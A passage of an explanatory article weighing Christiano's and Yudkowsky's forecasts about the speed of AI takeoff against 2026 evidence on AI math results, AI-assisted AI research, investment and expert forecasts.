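Yudkowsky had himself thought gold was unlikely. Christiano's 8 percent was close to the 9 percent that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and well above the superforecasters' 2 percent. The result is better evidence that people underestimated AI's progress in mathematics than that this progress is sudden. AI reached silver a year before gold, and Christiano's argument implies that the weaker result would come first.

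### AI research in 2026

The progress of AI research is more relevant to the original dispute than mathematics contests. In 2021 Christiano expected AI to automate its own development gradually, while people could still watch it happen. One milestone he described was AI that doubled the field's overall rate of progress, after allowing for every bottleneck. Yudkowsky could not see how anyone would measure that rate, and he suspected that the world would end before AI did all the research.

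In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring Christiano's milestone. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, as METR estimated, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If it caused less than half, as Tadepalli calculated, the figure is below 1.5. METR's finding also covers only one company and only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for.

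OpenAI gave a more detailed account of partial automation in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, staff gave its agents research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of them without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

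These percentages don't measure how much faster the research went. If agents instantly did 46 percent of all the work and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. The true gain is probably smaller, because staff choose which tasks to hand over, many research projects take months rather than hours, and checking the agents' work takes time.

Still, both reports fit Christiano's description of the approach to human-level AI better than Yudkowsky's. AI has become useful for AI research in stages, and several companies have had similar systems at about the same time. Christiano also expected investors to put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI well before it reached human level, whereas Yudkowsky thought regulation would prevent AI from earning enough to justify that investment. Large technology companies were investing on that scale in 2025.

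The reports are much weaker evidence about the takeoff itself. Yudkowsky allowed that useful coding tools would come before it, and he had always said that people would afterwards be able to point to earlier systems. World output has continued to grow at about its usual rate, as he predicted. Christiano's view is also consistent with this, because AI companies are still a small part of the economy, but growth cannot stay at that rate for long if he is right.

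Experts still disagree about what comes next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* on 27 November 2026. One participant, Ege Erdil, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

If those two events are treated as roughly the same, Erdil's forecast works out to a chance of about 10 percent a year until 2029 and 4 percent a year from then until 2040. He takes an early explosion seriously, but thinks it will probably take much longer if it does not come soon.

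### What would still tell them apart

The speed of the next few improvements would help show who is right. Christiano expects the time AI needs to double its own abilities to shrink in steps, perhaps from a year to six months and then three. If the doubling time took years to fall to a month and then fell to an hour, he would be wrong. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month or even an hour.

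It would also matter who made the decisive advance. Christiano said that he would be surprised if a clever idea from a neglected field produced a major commercial use of AI, and that a larger effect would surprise him more. If a small group overtook the leading companies with a design they had ignored, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Several large companies reaching each new level within months of one another would favour Christiano's, although one of them could still pull ahead at the end.

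The economic test may produce a result sooner than Christiano expected in 2018. Suppose Erdil's 20 percent case comes true and world output first doubles within a single year in 2030. A four-year doubling that finished by the end of 2029 would have to include 2026, when output grew by about 3 percent, so output would have to grow by about 25 percent a year from 2027 through 2029. Unless growth speeds up that much almost immediately, a one-year doubling in 2030 would count as sudden by Christiano's test, even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly. When Yudkowsky raised a similar case in 2021, Christiano said that such an early date would violate some of the assumptions behind his forecast, and that he would not give it much weight.
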